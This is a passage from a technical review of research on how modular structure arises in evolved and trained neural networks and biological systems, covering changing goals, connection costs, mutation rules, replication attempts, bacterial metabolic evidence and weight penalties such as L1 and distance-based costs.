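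Mengistu and colleagues ran 30 populations with a connection cost and 30 without. Both groups reached similar performance, but the populations with a cost reached it sooner, and their networks were significantly more modular and more hierarchical. These networks also solved far more of the intermediate problems. An intermediate problem counted as solved if some node's output, with a suitable cut-off, gave the right answer to it for every input. Networks without a cost tended to mix all the inputs in the first layer. Across the networks, the share of intermediate problems solved correlated at 0.87 with modularity and 0.96 with hierarchy.

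Modularity and hierarchy were closely correlated (0.92), so it was hard to tell which one mattered. To separate them, Mengistu and colleagues added a treatment that selected for high performance, low connection cost and low modularity. These networks were no more modular than networks selected for performance alone (p = 0.23), but they were more hierarchical, solved more of the intermediate problems, and adapted faster to a new task.

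This result makes it harder to attribute Clune and colleagues' adaptation times to modularity, because a connection cost can make networks adapt faster, and give them parts that solve recognisable subproblems, without making them more modular. Mengistu and colleagues concluded that hierarchy, independently of modularity, helps networks adapt. But they acknowledged elsewhere that sparseness could also speed up adaptation, and selection for low cost presumably made these networks sparser than the ones selected for performance alone. To separate the effects of hierarchy and sparseness, researchers would need to compare networks that have the same number of connections and differ only in how hierarchical they are.

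## Why would changing goals favour modules, and what else can do the same?

The usual argument is that modularly varying goals favour modules because a modular network has fewer weights to search over when the goal switches. A modular retina network has to change only its last step, whereas in a network that mixes the two halves throughout, almost any weight might have to change. The AI Safety Camp team counts each adjustable weight as one dimension of the search, so if the part that has to change contains a tenth of the weights, the search has a tenth as many dimensions.

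How much time this saves depends on the search method. Blind guessing gains a huge amount, because 20 weights with four possible values each have about a trillion settings, while two such weights have 16. Gradient descent gains much less. The team guessed that, close to a solution, gradient descent's running time grows in proportion to something between the square root of the number of weights and the number itself, so a tenfold cut in weights would make adaptation roughly 3 to 10 times faster. They expected a larger saving further from a solution, where the search can get stuck.

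Some biological theory supports the argument, but only for changes that affect one part. *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (Lorenz, Jeng and Deem, 2011) reviews calculations about populations climbing a single smooth fitness peak. Orr found that adaptation slows at least in proportion to the number of independent traits. Welch and Waxman then restricted each mutation to the traits in one module, and the slowdown remained. Modularity helped when a single trait was far from its best value, but could slow adaptation when all the traits were equally far off.

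The argument also compares a modular network with a typical non-modular one. Some unusual non-modular networks may need even fewer changes to switch goals, and repeatedly switching between the same goals could select for them.

### A model with an exact solution

Kashtan and colleagues built their 2009 model to show why changing goals produce modules, in a system simple enough to solve on paper. A linear network turns a list of N input numbers, v, into a list of N outputs, u, by the rule u = Av. The matrix A contains the network's weights, and its element a_ij is the strength of the effect of input j on output i. A is modular if its non-zero elements form separate blocks along the diagonal, so that each group of outputs depends only on its own group of inputs.

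A goal is a set of k inputs with a desired output for each. With the inputs as the columns of a matrix V and the desired outputs as the columns of U, the fitness of a network is

F(A) = F₀ − ε‖A‖² − ‖AV − U‖²,

where ‖ ‖² means the sum of the squares of a matrix's elements and F₀ is the highest possible benefit. The last term penalises wrong outputs. The term with ε is a connection cost on the strength of the weights, and ε is small because correct outputs matter more than cheap wiring.

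The weights move uphill on fitness, each at a rate proportional to the slope:

dA/dt = −2εA − 2(AV − U)Vᵀ,

where Vᵀ is V with its rows and columns exchanged and the unit of time makes the rate of evolution 1. This is the same as training a linear network by gradient descent, in very small steps, with a small penalty on squared weights. Kashtan and colleagues reported similar results when they replaced it with an evolutionary algorithm.

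Their smallest example has two inputs and two outputs. Goal 1 is to turn (1, 1) into (1, 1). If x and y are the weights from the two inputs to the first output, this requires

x + y = 1.

In the modular solution, x = 1 and y = 0, so the first output depends only on the first input. Setting x = y = 1/2 also works and halves the connection cost, from 1 to 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. The same is true for the second output, so the best network for goal 1 has all four weights at 1/2, and each output depends equally on both inputs.

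Goal 2 is to turn (1, −1) into (1, −1), which requires

x − y = 1.

The cheapest solution is again a mixture, x = 1/2 and y = −1/2. Only x = 1, y = 0 satisfies both goals.

To see why alternation leads there, let s = x + y and d = x − y. The equation of motion then separates:

Goal 1: ds/dt = 4 − (4 + 2ε)s, dd/dt = −2εd
Goal 2: ds/dt = −2εs, dd/dt = 4 − (4 + 2ε)d

Goal 1 quickly brings s close to 1 and barely changes d, while Goal 2 does the opposite, quickly bringing d close to 1 and barely changing s. When s and d are both 1, x is 1 and y is 0.

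Suppose ε = 0.01 and the weights start at x = 0.9, y = 0.5. After one unit of time under goal 1, they are about 0.70 and 0.31. After one more unit under goal 2, they are about 0.98 and 0.00, which is almost the modular solution. If goal 1 stays fixed instead, the weights reach the line x + y = 1 just as quickly, but then move slowly along it towards x = y = 1/2. The difference between them takes about 115 units of time to shrink to a tenth of its size.

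The same thing happens in larger networks. When a goal has k independent input-output pairs, the weights settle quickly in k directions and move only at the slow rate 2ε in the other N − k. If the alternating goals together supply at least N independent pairs, no slow directions remain. Kashtan and colleagues gave an example with three inputs, three outputs and two pairs per goal. The modular solution had a penalty of 5ε, compared with 3.7ε for the best non-modular solution to one of the goals, yet alternation led quickly to the modular one. When the goals stopped changing, modularity decayed over a time of about 1/ε.

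The model also explains the speed-up. The time to reach the optimum is about 1/ε with a fixed goal but hardly depends on ε with varying goals, so the speed-up is proportional to the fixed-goal time. In the logic circuits, it grew as the fixed-goal time to the power 0.7. The agreement is only rough, and a harder goal means a smaller ε in the model but a more complicated function in the circuits. The model also has no local peaks for a population to get stuck on, which Kashtan and colleagues named as a limitation.

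### What does the work in the model?

Alternating the goals brings the weights to x = 1, y = 0 even without a connection cost (ε = 0), so the cost is not what produces modules here. When the goal is fixed, the cost pulls the network away from modularity, because it sums the squared weights, and two weights of 1/2 give a smaller sum than one weight of 1.

Clune and colleagues found the opposite, but they penalised the number or length of connections regardless of weight, so one connection incurred a smaller penalty than two. Kashtan and colleagues reported similar conclusions with other penalties, including the sum of absolute weights. In the two-input example, however, that sum is 1 at both x = 1, y = 0 and x = y = 1/2, so it puts no pressure on a modular network to change. Whether a penalty on connection strength favours or opposes modules can therefore depend on its exact form.

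The goals must also switch fast enough. If each goal lasts much longer than 1/ε (100 units of time in the example), the weights have time to reach that goal's non-modular optimum. The two goals need not get equal time, but the result no longer holds if one goal's share of the time falls to about ε.

Alternating between goals leads to whatever solution they share, which need not be modular. Suppose goal 2 instead requires the network to turn (1, −1) into (0, 0). Then x must equal y, and both goals are satisfied only when every weight is 1/2. Alternating these goals quickly leads to a network in which every output depends on every input. Kashtan and colleagues noted this possibility and suggested that it might explain why random goals sometimes speed up evolution. In larger networks, most pairs of random goals have no common solution, so the weights circle around a compromise that is poor for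 both.

For linear networks, this answers a question that Kashtan and Alon's control with random goals left open. A solution shared by the goals makes alternating between them work, and modules appear if that solution is modular.

The simplest version of the model doesn't support the argument about search dimensions, because once the network reaches the common solution, it doesn't have to change when the goal switches. Presenting both goals at once would produce the same network, as Kashtan and colleagues acknowledged. In the retina task, by contrast, no single network can compute both AND and OR correctly without an input that indicates which one applies.

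Kashtan and colleagues therefore added a version in which the two goals have slightly different modular solutions. One weight has to be 1 for one goal and 1.1 for the other, while the rest can stay the same. The network became modular and then moved back and forth between the two solutions. It adapted almost completely only if each goal lasted long enough for that weight to change between 1 and 1.1, but not long enough for the slow drift towards a non-modular optimum to dominate. This version is closer to the simulations, in which a small part of each circuit changed each time the goal switched.

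### Defining a modular change

The 2009 definition of a modular goal requires separate groups of outputs, so it excludes the retina task, which has only one output. The AI Safety Camp team wanted a definition that included the retina task, so they based theirs on the networks that solve the goals.

Suppose two loss functions, L1 and L2, measure a network's error on two goals. Switching between them is a modular change if there are networks N1 and N2 that reach the lowest possible loss on L1 and L2 respectively and differ only in the parameters of a single submodule. If the networks differ in several submodules, those count together as one. The definition applies only to networks with many more parameters than they need.

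On the retina task, N1 could combine two detectors with an AND, and N2 could combine the same two detectors with an OR. The definition requires only that such a pair exist, not that training will find it. The argument about search dimensions was meant to show that training would find it.

A commenter pointed out that the definition is far too broad. Large networks can often perform a task with, say, 10 per cent of their parameters. For any two goals, however unrelated, one can therefore build N1 and N2 with the same idle 90 per cent and let them differ only in the 10 per cent that performs the task. If that 10 per cent counts as a submodule, a change between any two goals is modular.

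The team accepted the objection. A repaired definition would have to require the unchanged part to do useful work, and one reply suggested measuring how much information a module shares with the output. Even that might not be enough, because two networks could share a large, useful but highly interconnected part and differ only in a small attachment. The definition requires the difference to be confined to one place, but does not require the rest to divide into modules.

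### Several demands at once

If modules can form because one network has to satisfy several goals, the goals may not need to alternate. In *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, Espinosa-Soto and Wagner (2010) tested a version of this idea in simulated gene networks. They objected that many biological structures face stable demands. For example, the genes that lay out a fly's segments behave as a module, but the demands on those segments seem unlikely to keep changing in a modular way.

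Espinosa-Soto and Wagner evolved 200 populations of 10-gene networks in which genes could switch one another on or off. Each gene was active (+1) or inactive (−1), and its next state depended on the sum of the signals from the genes that regulated it. For the first 500 generations, they selected for networks that settled into one pattern of activity, pattern I. For another 1,500 generations, they selected for networks that could produce both pattern I and a new pattern II, depending on their starting state. Five genes had the same state in both patterns and five had opposite states. Each test began with some genes in the wrong state, so networks also had to correct errors.

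Modularity rose in most populations. In one example, Q rose from 0.18 to 0.39, and the modules in the final network matched exactly the five genes that stayed the same and the five that changed. Across 300 further populations, genes from the same group became more likely to share a module, and genes from different groups became less likely to. The higher modularity lasted for at least 10,000 generations while selection for both patterns continued.

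The rule for updating a gene shows why. Let S be the total signal that a gene receives from the five unchanging genes, and D the total it receives from the other five in pattern I. In pattern II, D changes sign. The gene's total input is therefore

S + D in pattern I, and S − D in pattern II.

Leaving ties aside, a gene that must stay the same needs both totals to have the same sign, so S must be larger than D in magnitude. A gene that must change needs opposite signs, so D must be larger. Each gene must therefore get its stronger combined signal from its own group, and connections from the other group make it easier for errors to reverse which of S and D is larger.

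Modularity did not rise when patterns I and II differed in all 10 genes. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner took this as evidence that modules need both genes that differ between patterns and genes that stay the same. This is a weak control, however, because under the same rule, reversing every gene reverses every total. A network that can hold pattern I can therefore also hold its mirror image, pattern II, apart from ties. Better evidence is that adding a third pattern, which split the genes into smaller groups, raised both modularity and the number of modules.

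The modules were also useful later. Networks that had evolved three patterns acquired a fourth much faster if the new pattern combined the existing modules in a new way than if it was random. Parter and colleagues found something similar under varying goals, but here a single network kept all its old abilities.

The networks were sparse throughout, as in most of the experiments on modularity. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner made a gene with two regulators equally likely to lose or gain a connection, and the networks ended up with two or three regulators per gene. The same mutation rule applied before and after pattern II was introduced, so it can't explain the rise in modularity by itself, but the result might be weaker in densely connected networks.

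### Mutations that multiply

Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues (2013), in *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, got modules with neither changing goals nor a connection cost, by using a different mutation rule. Most simulations with adjustable weights mutate a weight by adding a random number to it. Friedlander and colleagues argued that multiplying it by a random number is more realistic. Mutations tend to add to or subtract from the energy with which molecules bind, and the strength of an interaction depends exponentially on that energy, so the effects of successive mutations on that strength multiply.

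They illustrated the difference with the same equation as goal 1 above, x + y = 1, but with no penalty for large weights. Populations spread out along the whole line under additive mutations, but gathered near x = 1, y = 0 or x = 0, y = 1 under multiplicative ones. A mutation that changes a weight by 10 per cent moves a weight of 0.5 by 0.05 but a weight of 0.001 by only 0.0001, so a weight that comes close to zero tends to stay there.

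Multiplying weights by numbers around 1 also shrinks them slightly more than it enlarges them, because undoing a halving takes a doubling. The result does not depend on this bias, since it also held with a rule that made increases and decreases equally likely.

The main experiments used a network with two layers of weights, A and B, and selected for a product AB equal to a target matrix G. When G is the identity matrix, each output should copy its corresponding input. Any invertible A achieves this if B is its inverse, so almost all perfect solutions are non-modular. Populations of 500 reached high fitness under both mutation rules, but only multiplicative mutations produced modular layers. When G had larger blocks, A and B developed the same blocks.

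Even when the target G had no zeros, and therefore no modules, multiplicative mutations made the network as sparse as a perfect solution allows. For a D × D target, they produced D² − D weights close to zero, which is 6 of the 18 weights when D = 3.

Multiplicative mutations produce sparseness, but whether the sparse network is modular depends on the goal. In these experiments G specified the right output for every possible input, so the goal determined which outputs should depend on which inputs. The single pair in goal 1 does not determine this, because both outputs could depend on the same input and still satisfy the goal. The network would then be sparse but not modular. Selection also had to be fairly lenient, because very strict selection stopped populations from escaping non-modular solutions.

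### Gene transfer

The exchange of genetic material between individuals may also cause modularity. Lorenz and colleagues describe simulations in which organisms swapped stretches of their genomes while the environment changed. Modularity rose, but it stayed at the level of random networks if either the swapping or the environmental change was missing. The number of connections was constant, so the rise did not come from networks becoming sparser.

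The environmental changes were random and shared no subgoals. Modules were useful because a piece swapped into a new genome works better if it depends little on the rest. Standard gradient descent trains one network at a time, so it has no equivalent of this exchange.

### Telling the explanations apart

The four explanations agree that modules can arise without anyone rewarding them, but they differ on the conditions:

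| Proposed cause | When modules should form | What should prevent them |
|---|---|---|
| Changing goals | Goals alternate and have the same modular solution, or nearly the same one | Keeping one goal fixed |
| Several demands at once | One network must produce patterns that partly overlap | Selecting for only one pattern |
| Multiplicative mutations | The goal is modular, even if it never changes | Using additive mutations |
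| Gene transfer | The environment changes, even at random | Stopping either the transfer or the change |

Evidence from living things is harder to assign to one cause. Bacteria that live in changing environments tend to have more modular metabolic networks than bacteria that live in stable ones, such as parasites inside cells. Kashtan and colleagues cited this as evidence that changing goals favour modules. But Espinosa-Soto and Wagner pointed out that a bacterium in a changing environment also has to produce several patterns of gene activity within its lifetime, so their own explanation predicts the same difference.

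A variation on the retina task could distinguish between those two explanations. Suppose the network had a ninth input that indicated whether the current goal was AND or OR. One set of weights could then solve both goals, so no weight would have to change when the goal switched. The extra input should remove the pressure for modules if they form because they help a population adapt faster, but modules should still appear if they form because a single network has to meet several demands without interference.

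## Has the changing-goals result held up?

Attempts to reproduce the effect of changing goals have had mixed results. Clune and colleagues found the effect on the retina task in 2013, but the AI Safety Camp team did not when they tried the same task in 2022. The original work also found that a fixed goal produces non-modular networks, and this result has more support. Both teams saw it, and Ellefsen and colleagues described it in 2019 as the usual outcome of evolution on the retina task.

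Reviews can make the evidence for changing goals look broader than it is. Kashtan and Alon worked on both the earlier simulations and the 2009 mathematical model, so the model explains their result without independently replicating it. Yet Lorenz and colleagues wrote in their review that the model had confirmed the simulations.

### The 2022 attempt

The AI Safety Camp team evolved small neural networks on the retina task, either with the goal fixed at left AND right or with the goal switching between AND and OR. In Kashtan and Alon's experiment, switching had raised normalised modularity (Qm) from about 0.15 to 0.35. The team's networks were non-modular in both conditions, even when the team varied mutation rates, selection strategies and population sizes.

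The team used a simpler way of choosing which networks would reproduce than the original experiment had. They argued that this shouldn't matter if changing goals are as general a cause of modularity as Kashtan and Alon had suggested. That is a fair argument when testing how general the effect is, but the change makes the attempt a weaker test of whether the original result was correct under the original conditions. The team also skipped the logic circuits, where the original effect had been larger, because the neural networks were simpler to program.

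The team therefore said only that the replication had "mostly failed", and began work on a more exact one. In a later post, they still described the retina result as unreplicated. They asked volunteers to try the logic circuits and said that Kashtan still had the original code and seemed happy to share it. No report of an exact replication or a new test of the circuits seems to have followed.

The team acknowledged another possible explanation, that their program couldn't find modular networks under any conditions. They could have checked this by adding a connection cost. If modules had appeared with a cost but not with changing goals, the search would probably not have been at fault. The team planned to repeat the 2013 experiment, which would have provided this check.

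### Why did one team find the effect and the other not?

The team's simpler selection scheme is probably not the reason. Clune and colleagues also departed from the original scheme, and changing goals still raised modularity. In their runs without a connection cost, the algorithm picked two networks at random and, unless they tied, copied the one that performed better. They kept the mutations essentially as Kashtan and Alon had them.

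The rate of switching is a more plausible explanation for the failure. Clune and colleagues found that the effect weakened when goals changed too slowly, and the team did not mention this rate among the settings they varied. Limits on connections and nodes may also have mattered. Kashtan and Alon restricted the number of incoming connections per neuron, and Clune and colleagues allowed at most eight, four and two nodes in the three layers between the pixels and the output. The team mentioned no such limits. A network with fewer limits has more ways to adapt to a switch without dividing into modules, but nobody has tested whether this explains the failure.

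The 2013 result deserves more weight than the 2022 one. Clune and colleagues ran each treatment 50 times and released their code and data, whereas the 2022 posts came from about ten weeks of part-time work. However, the 2013 paper's main results for changing goals are Q scores, which don't show whether the modules matched the left and right halves of the task. It seems likely that changing goals can make small evolved networks more modular, but that the effect depends on details nobody has fully identified.

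Clune and colleagues cited earlier failures to produce modules, including a 2010 study by Clune and others of an algorithm called HyperNEAT. They were describing attempts made without changing goals or other special help, so these failures suggest that modules rarely appear by luck, but they are not evidence against changing goals.

### Networks tuned to one switch

The team proposed that repeatedly switching between the same two goals, AND and OR, might select for non-modular networks. Among all the networks that perform perfectly on AND, a few non-modular ones may need even less rewiring than a modular network to perform perfectly on OR. If the goal changes only once, nothing has favoured those few networks beforehand. If it switches hundreds of times, selection favours whichever networks handle that switch best. Kashtan and Alon had observed that the region where solutions to the two goals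 lie close together seems to consist of modular networks, but the team suggested that some networks in that region might be non-modular.

The logic goals show that such networks can exist. Write a for X XOR Y and b for Z XOR W, so that the goals are a AND b and a OR b. The OR goal can be rewritten as

a OR b = (a AND b) OR (a XOR b).

The last term, a XOR b, is 1 when an odd number of the four inputs are 1. A circuit can compute it without computing a or b, for example by comparing X with Z and Y with W first.

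Now suppose one part of a circuit computes a AND b in some tangled way, with output F, and another part checks for an odd number of 1s, with output H. Three more NAND gates combine them:

D = NAND(F, F), E = NAND(H, H), output = NAND(D, E).

The circuit outputs F OR H, which meets the OR goal. Moving one of the output gate's inputs from E to D changes the output to F, which meets the AND goal. This circuit switches goals with one changed connection, while Kashtan and Alon's modular circuits needed two. No part of it has to correspond to either subgoal.

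But the tangled circuit handles only some changes well. If the next goal is a AND NOT b, the output must be 1 when a = 1 and b = 0, and 0 when a = 0 and b = 1. F is 0 and H is 1 in both cases, so no new way of combining F and H will work, and evolution would have to rebuild the circuit's internal gates. A modular circuit would only have to change its last step. The tangled circuit also takes more than 20 gates when built in the obvious way, compared with 11 for the modular one, so a tight limit on gates would exclude it. This may be one reason why Kashtan and Alon's circuits were modular.

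There is good evidence that repetition does not always have this effect. Clune and colleagues also switched goals repeatedly on the retina task, and modularity rose. In the 2008 study of facilitated variation, logic circuits evolved under varying goals adapted quickly to new combinations of the same subgoals, which circuits tuned to particular switches should not do. The team's diagnosis might still explain their own networks, but they offered it as an untested conjecture.

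### Never repeating a goal

They proposed randomly sampled modularly varying goals (RMVG) as a remedy. They would draw each new goal from a large set with the same subgoals, and would never repeat a goal, or would repeat it too rarely for a network to become tuned to it. The random goals in Kashtan and Alon's control, by contrast, had no subgoals in common. The team hoped RMVG would produce modules without a connection cost, but thought the networks might instead fail to learn anything.

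The team suggested a test of RMVG in modern networks trained by gradient descent. A network would see two handwritten digits, M1 and M2, and learn to output

a × M1 + b × M2,

with new values of a and b every so often. The network would not receive a and b as inputs, and could learn about them only from its errors. Recognising the two digits would stay useful throughout. This task also has an endless supply of goals. On the retina task, each half gives a yes or a no, and only 10 of the 16 ways to turn two such answers into one depend on both.

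A reader of the team's posts tried a version of this with gradient descent and reported the results in a forum comment. One set of networks learned to add the two digits for all 100 epochs (passes through the training data). The other set got new whole-number values of a and b, between -8 and 8 but never zero, every 10 epochs, and then spent the last 10 epochs on plain addition. To measure modularity, the reader kept one digit fixed, changed the other, and compared the network's activity before (v) and after (w):

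shift = |v − w| / √(|v| |w|),

where | | is the length of a list of activations. In a network with a separate part for each digit, the part for the unchanged digit should stay the same, so the shift should be smaller. It averaged about 0.68 with the fixed goal and 0.55 with varying goals, over about four runs each.

The shift fell by about a fifth, as the team had hoped, but this is weak evidence of modularity. Even a perfectly divided network would have a shift above zero, since the part for the changed digit has to respond, and nobody worked out what such a network would score. The shift could also fall for reasons unrelated to modules, such as more of the network's activity being the same for every image. The average excludes the runs with varying goals that failed to learn the task. The reader was also unsatisfied with the measure.

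Even with a better measure, the test couldn't have shown whether RMVG improves on ordinary changing goals. That would take a third set of networks that switched back and forth between the same two goals.

### Many tasks at once

Most modern networks learn many things in the same period of training, which differs in principle from switching between goals and may not have the same effect. A network trained on several tasks together usually receives an input that indicates the current task, like the ninth input in the variation on the retina task, so any pressure towards modules must come from having to meet several demands at once.

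Neuroscience work on this often builds on Yang and colleagues, who in 2019 trained single networks to perform many cognitive tasks. They introduced a measure of how much each unit's activity varies in one task compared with another. Its absolute value ranges from 0, for a unit that varies equally in both tasks, to 1, for a unit that varies in only one.

Saha and colleagues applied this measure to two unrelated tasks in networks trained on 11 of Yang's tasks. In networks whose units used softplus, a smooth curve that never goes below zero, the average was 0.74, and 74 per cent of the units specialised in one task. In networks that used tanh, an S-shaped curve from -1 to 1, the average was 0.39, and 30 per cent specialised. Training on many tasks therefore doesn't determine by itself whether units specialise. The choice of curve, which engineers make for other reasons, can have a large effect.

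The most direct comparison comes from a preprint, *Task-structured Modularity Emerges in Artificial Networks and Aligns with Brain Architecture*, which reports that recurrent networks became more modular when they learned several tasks, either together or one after another, than when they learned only one. This suggests that switching between tasks is not essential. But the comparison is a weak test, because a network can be more modular than a single-task network without dividing cleanly into modules.

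Networks trained on many tasks can be far from modular. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025), networks trained on tasks with separable parts learned non-modular solutions when their neurons had no noise, or had noise that did not grow with their activity. *Growing Brains* (2023) trained recurrent networks on many cognitive tasks with an L1 penalty on the sum of absolute weights and found no spatially grouped modules. Such modules did appear with a penalty that favoured local connections. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) links the division of labour in multitask networks to sparse connections.

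Presenting tasks in blocks can produce modules under gradient descent if the network has a suitable design. Sandbrink, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units*, trained a linear network in which gates controlled how much each set of weights contributed to the output. Gradient descent adjusted both the weights and the gates, but the gates changed faster and had to stay positive and within bounds. Different sets of weights came to specialise in different tasks, and the gates came to turn on the right set for each task. The network could then handle new combinations of tasks and subtasks.

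Slow switching between goals weakened modularity in Clune and colleagues' evolved networks, but training Sandbrink and colleagues' networks with longer blocks made their gates switch between tasks faster. This makes sense if most of the change happens in the gates, because the weights for an inactive task can then stay as they are. However, the designers had already provided separate sets of weights and gates to switch between them. The result shows that training can turn these sets of weights into useful modules, but it is weaker evidence that modules would form in a network without them.

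### Do variable habitats make bacteria modular?

The claim that bacteria in changing environments have more modular metabolisms comes from Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2007), in *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*. They drew a network for each of 117 species, with a node for each chemical and a connection wherever a reaction turns one chemical into another. They then sorted the species into six classes by how much their environments vary, from bacteria that can live only with a host to soil bacteria. The correlation between this ranking and Qm was 0.63.

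They also described a case that looks like the decay of modules under a fixed goal. *E. coli*, which moves between its host and the outside world, has separate pathways for making histidine and purines. Both pathways produce a chemical called AICAR. When histidine is available from outside, *E. coli* can shut down the histidine pathway and still make purines. *Buchnera*, a related bacterium that lives inside aphids, always makes histidine for its host. AICAR from the histidine pathway is therefore always available for making purines, and the two pathways have partly merged.

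The overall correlation is less secure than this example. Species in variable habitats tend to have larger metabolic networks, and when Parter and colleagues removed the effect of network size statistically, the correlation fell to 0.24. That corresponds to about 6 per cent of the remaining variation in modularity, compared with about 40 per cent before. When they instead shrank every network to 60 nodes before measuring it, the correlation was 0.59.

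Zhou and Nakhleh (2012), in *Convergent evolution of modularity in metabolic networks through different community structures*, examined the role of network size. Using networks with enzymes as nodes, they found the same trend in modularity across habitats as Parter and colleagues. But the number of enzymes followed an identical trend and had a correlation of 0.85 with modularity, even though Qm is supposed to correct for size. When they compared only species with similar numbers of enzymes, habitat made a significant difference in 4 of 16 groups. They concluded that most of the apparent effect of habitat may disappear after accounting for the number of enzymes. Chance alone would give about one significant group in 16, so a small effect could remain.

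A more damaging result came from repeating the analysis with better data. *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?* (Takemoto, 2013) used 115 of the same species and the same habitat classes. The correlation was 0.31 with an early version of a database of metabolic reactions and -0.03 with the latest version, in which the networks had 59 per cent more chemicals on average.

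Takemoto suggested that the update removed the correlation because the new reactions affected the networks differently depending on habitat. For species in variable habitats, they tended to link chemicals already in the network, which blurs the boundaries between modules. For species confined to a host, they more often added whole new pathways, which can form modules of their own. If this explanation is right, the original correlation came largely from gaps in knowledge of the reactions. Differences in method probably mattered too, because even with the early data, Takemoto found a correlation only about half as large as the one Parter and colleagues had reported.

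Habitat could still affect modularity. Takemoto argued that the six classes may be a poor measure of how much a habitat varies, and Zhou and Nakhleh pointed out apparent errors in them, such as a free-living marine species listed as living only with a host. Takemoto and Borjigin (2011), in *Metabolic Network Modularity in Archaea Depends on Growth Conditions*, found no link between habitat variability and modularity in archaea, another group of single-celled organisms, but this was a weaker test because archaeal habitats are less diverse than bacterial ones. One of Zhou and Nakhleh's comparisons supports the original idea. Bacteria that can live with or without oxygen had more modular networks than those that need it, and the number of enzymes did not differ significantly between the two groups.

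Even a solid correlation would not show what caused it. Zhou and Nakhleh noted that the causation could run the other way, because modular species could be better able to spread into varied habitats. Samal, Wagner and Martin (2011), in *Environmental versatility promotes modularity in genome-scale metabolic networks*, proposed that modules are a by-product of having to survive in several chemical environments. Like Espinosa-Soto and Wagner's explanation, this does not require the environment to keep switching.

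## Which penalties make gradient descent find modules?

To charge for connections under gradient descent, engineers add a cost to the quantity that training lowers:

total loss = task loss + λ × cost.

The task loss measures the network's errors, and λ sets how much extra error is acceptable for each unit reduction in connection cost. An evolutionary algorithm can use the number of connections as the cost, as Clune and colleagues did in one of their experiments. Gradient descent can't, because a small change to a weight usually leaves that number the same. It needs a cost that responds to small changes. The standard choices are the sum of squared weights (L2) and the sum of absolute weights (L1), which have different effects on modules.

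### Squared and absolute weights

Consider a linear network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, which has to copy its inputs to its outputs. If the matrix W₁ holds the weights into the hidden units and W₂ the weights out of them, the task requires

W₂W₁ = I,

where I is the identity matrix, with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere.

In one solution, both matrices are the identity, so each hidden unit carries one input. In another, W₁ rotates the inputs by 45 degrees, so the hidden units carry

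(x₁ − x₂)/√2 and (x₁ + x₂)/√2,

and W₂ rotates them back. Neither solution makes any errors, so only the cost can distinguish them:

| | Inputs kept apart | Inputs mixed, then unmixed |
|---|---|---|
| Non-zero weights | 4 | 8 |
| Sum of squared weights | 4 | 4 |
| Sum of absolute weights | 4 | 5.66 |

An L2 penalty has the same value for each of them, because a rotation never changes a sum of squares. An L1 penalty favours separation, because the sum of absolute weights is at least 4 for any solution to this task and equals 4 only when each input has its own hidden unit.

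The L2 penalty pulls a weight towards zero in proportion to its size, so the pull fades as the weight shrinks. The L1 penalty pulls equally hard on large and small weights, so weights that do little for the task end up at or very near zero.

In Kashtan and colleagues' smallest example, L2 worked against modules and L1 was neutral, because a single goal did not determine which outputs should depend on which inputs. Here the task does determine this, and training determines only how the hidden units carry the information.

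However, keeping inputs separate does not always produce modules. With four inputs and 32 hidden units, the solution to the copying task with the smallest L1 penalty uses one hidden unit per input and leaves the other 28 unused, so no groups of units form. Qian, Liang and Fiete trained linear networks of this size in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*. L1 gave sparse wiring that they did not count as modular, and L2 gave dense wiring. The L1 result might still be enough for someone who only wants to trace each input through the network.

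### Charging by distance

L1 and L2 both ignore where neurons are. If two neurons in the same layer change places and take their weights with them, neither the task loss nor the penalty changes. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, conjectured that this is why artificial networks are less modular than brains, where long connections cost more. Their method, brain-inspired modular training, gives every neuron a position and uses the cost

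Σ d|w|,

where w is a connection's weight and d is its length. (They added a similar charge for each neuron's threshold.) In their experiments with formulas, a connection straight to the next layer had a length of 0.1, while one that also crossed the full width of the network had a length of about 2.1. The same weight therefore cost about 21 times as much on the long connection. If all the lengths were equal, the cost would be an ordinary L1 penalty.

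Gradient descent can weaken a long connection but can't move a neuron. A useful neuron that starts on the wrong side of the network may keep its long connections, because weakening them would increase the task loss. Every 200 training steps, Liu and colleagues therefore took the neurons with the largest total weights and, for each one, made the swap within its layer that reduced the connection cost most, if any did. The neurons kept their weights, so the network's output stayed the same.

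A swap can't make a network more modular by itself, since the same neurons stay connected. But it changes which connections are long, and so which ones the penalty weakens most afterward. In most experiments the program could also swap inputs and outputs. This largely answers the objection to Jacobs and Jordan's earlier work on short connections, which was that the experimenters had built the modules in through the layout.

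The method recovered the structure of several formulas. One network had to compute

y₁ = x₂² + sin(πx₄) and y₂ = (x₁ + x₃)³,

and training split it into two parallel modules, one for x₂ and x₄ and the other for x₁ and x₃. Another network had to compute

y = √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²).

One of its layers ended up with a single active neuron, whose activity closely followed the sum under the square root.

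Liu and colleagues tested what distance adds to L1 by comparing L1 alone with their full method on a task with the outputs x₁x₄ + x₂x₃ and x₁x₄ − x₂x₃. L1 alone gave a fairly sparse network without modules, while the full method gave two parallel modules and a lower error. This is useful evidence, but it comes from one small task, and they judged the network's structure by looking at a drawing of it.

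The modules were harder to interpret when the task had no obvious parts. A network trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59 formed three modules side by side, which Liu and colleagues compared to voters in a majority vote. But removing one module cut accuracy from 100 per cent to between 15 and 34 per cent, depending on the module. In a majority vote, the two remaining modules should usually have been enough, so it seems more likely that each module supplied a different part of the evidence. The number of modules also depended on the random starting weights, and random changes of about a millionth to those weights noticeably altered the later layers.

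Liu and colleagues described the loss of performance as modest or absent. Accuracy stayed at 100 per cent on three tasks and fell from 98.5 to 98.0 per cent on handwritten digits. On the four tasks with numerical outputs, errors remained small but were 1.3 to 11 times as large as without the method. All were toy problems that an ordinary laptop processor could handle within two hours.

### Recurrent networks with positions

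Achterberg, Akarca and colleagues applied a similar cost to recurrent networks in a 2023 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. A follow-up by some of the same researchers, Sheeran, Ham and colleagues (2024), in *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy*, sets out the method. It places 100 neurons at evenly spaced points in a 5 × 5 × 4 box and uses the cost

Σ |w × d × c|,

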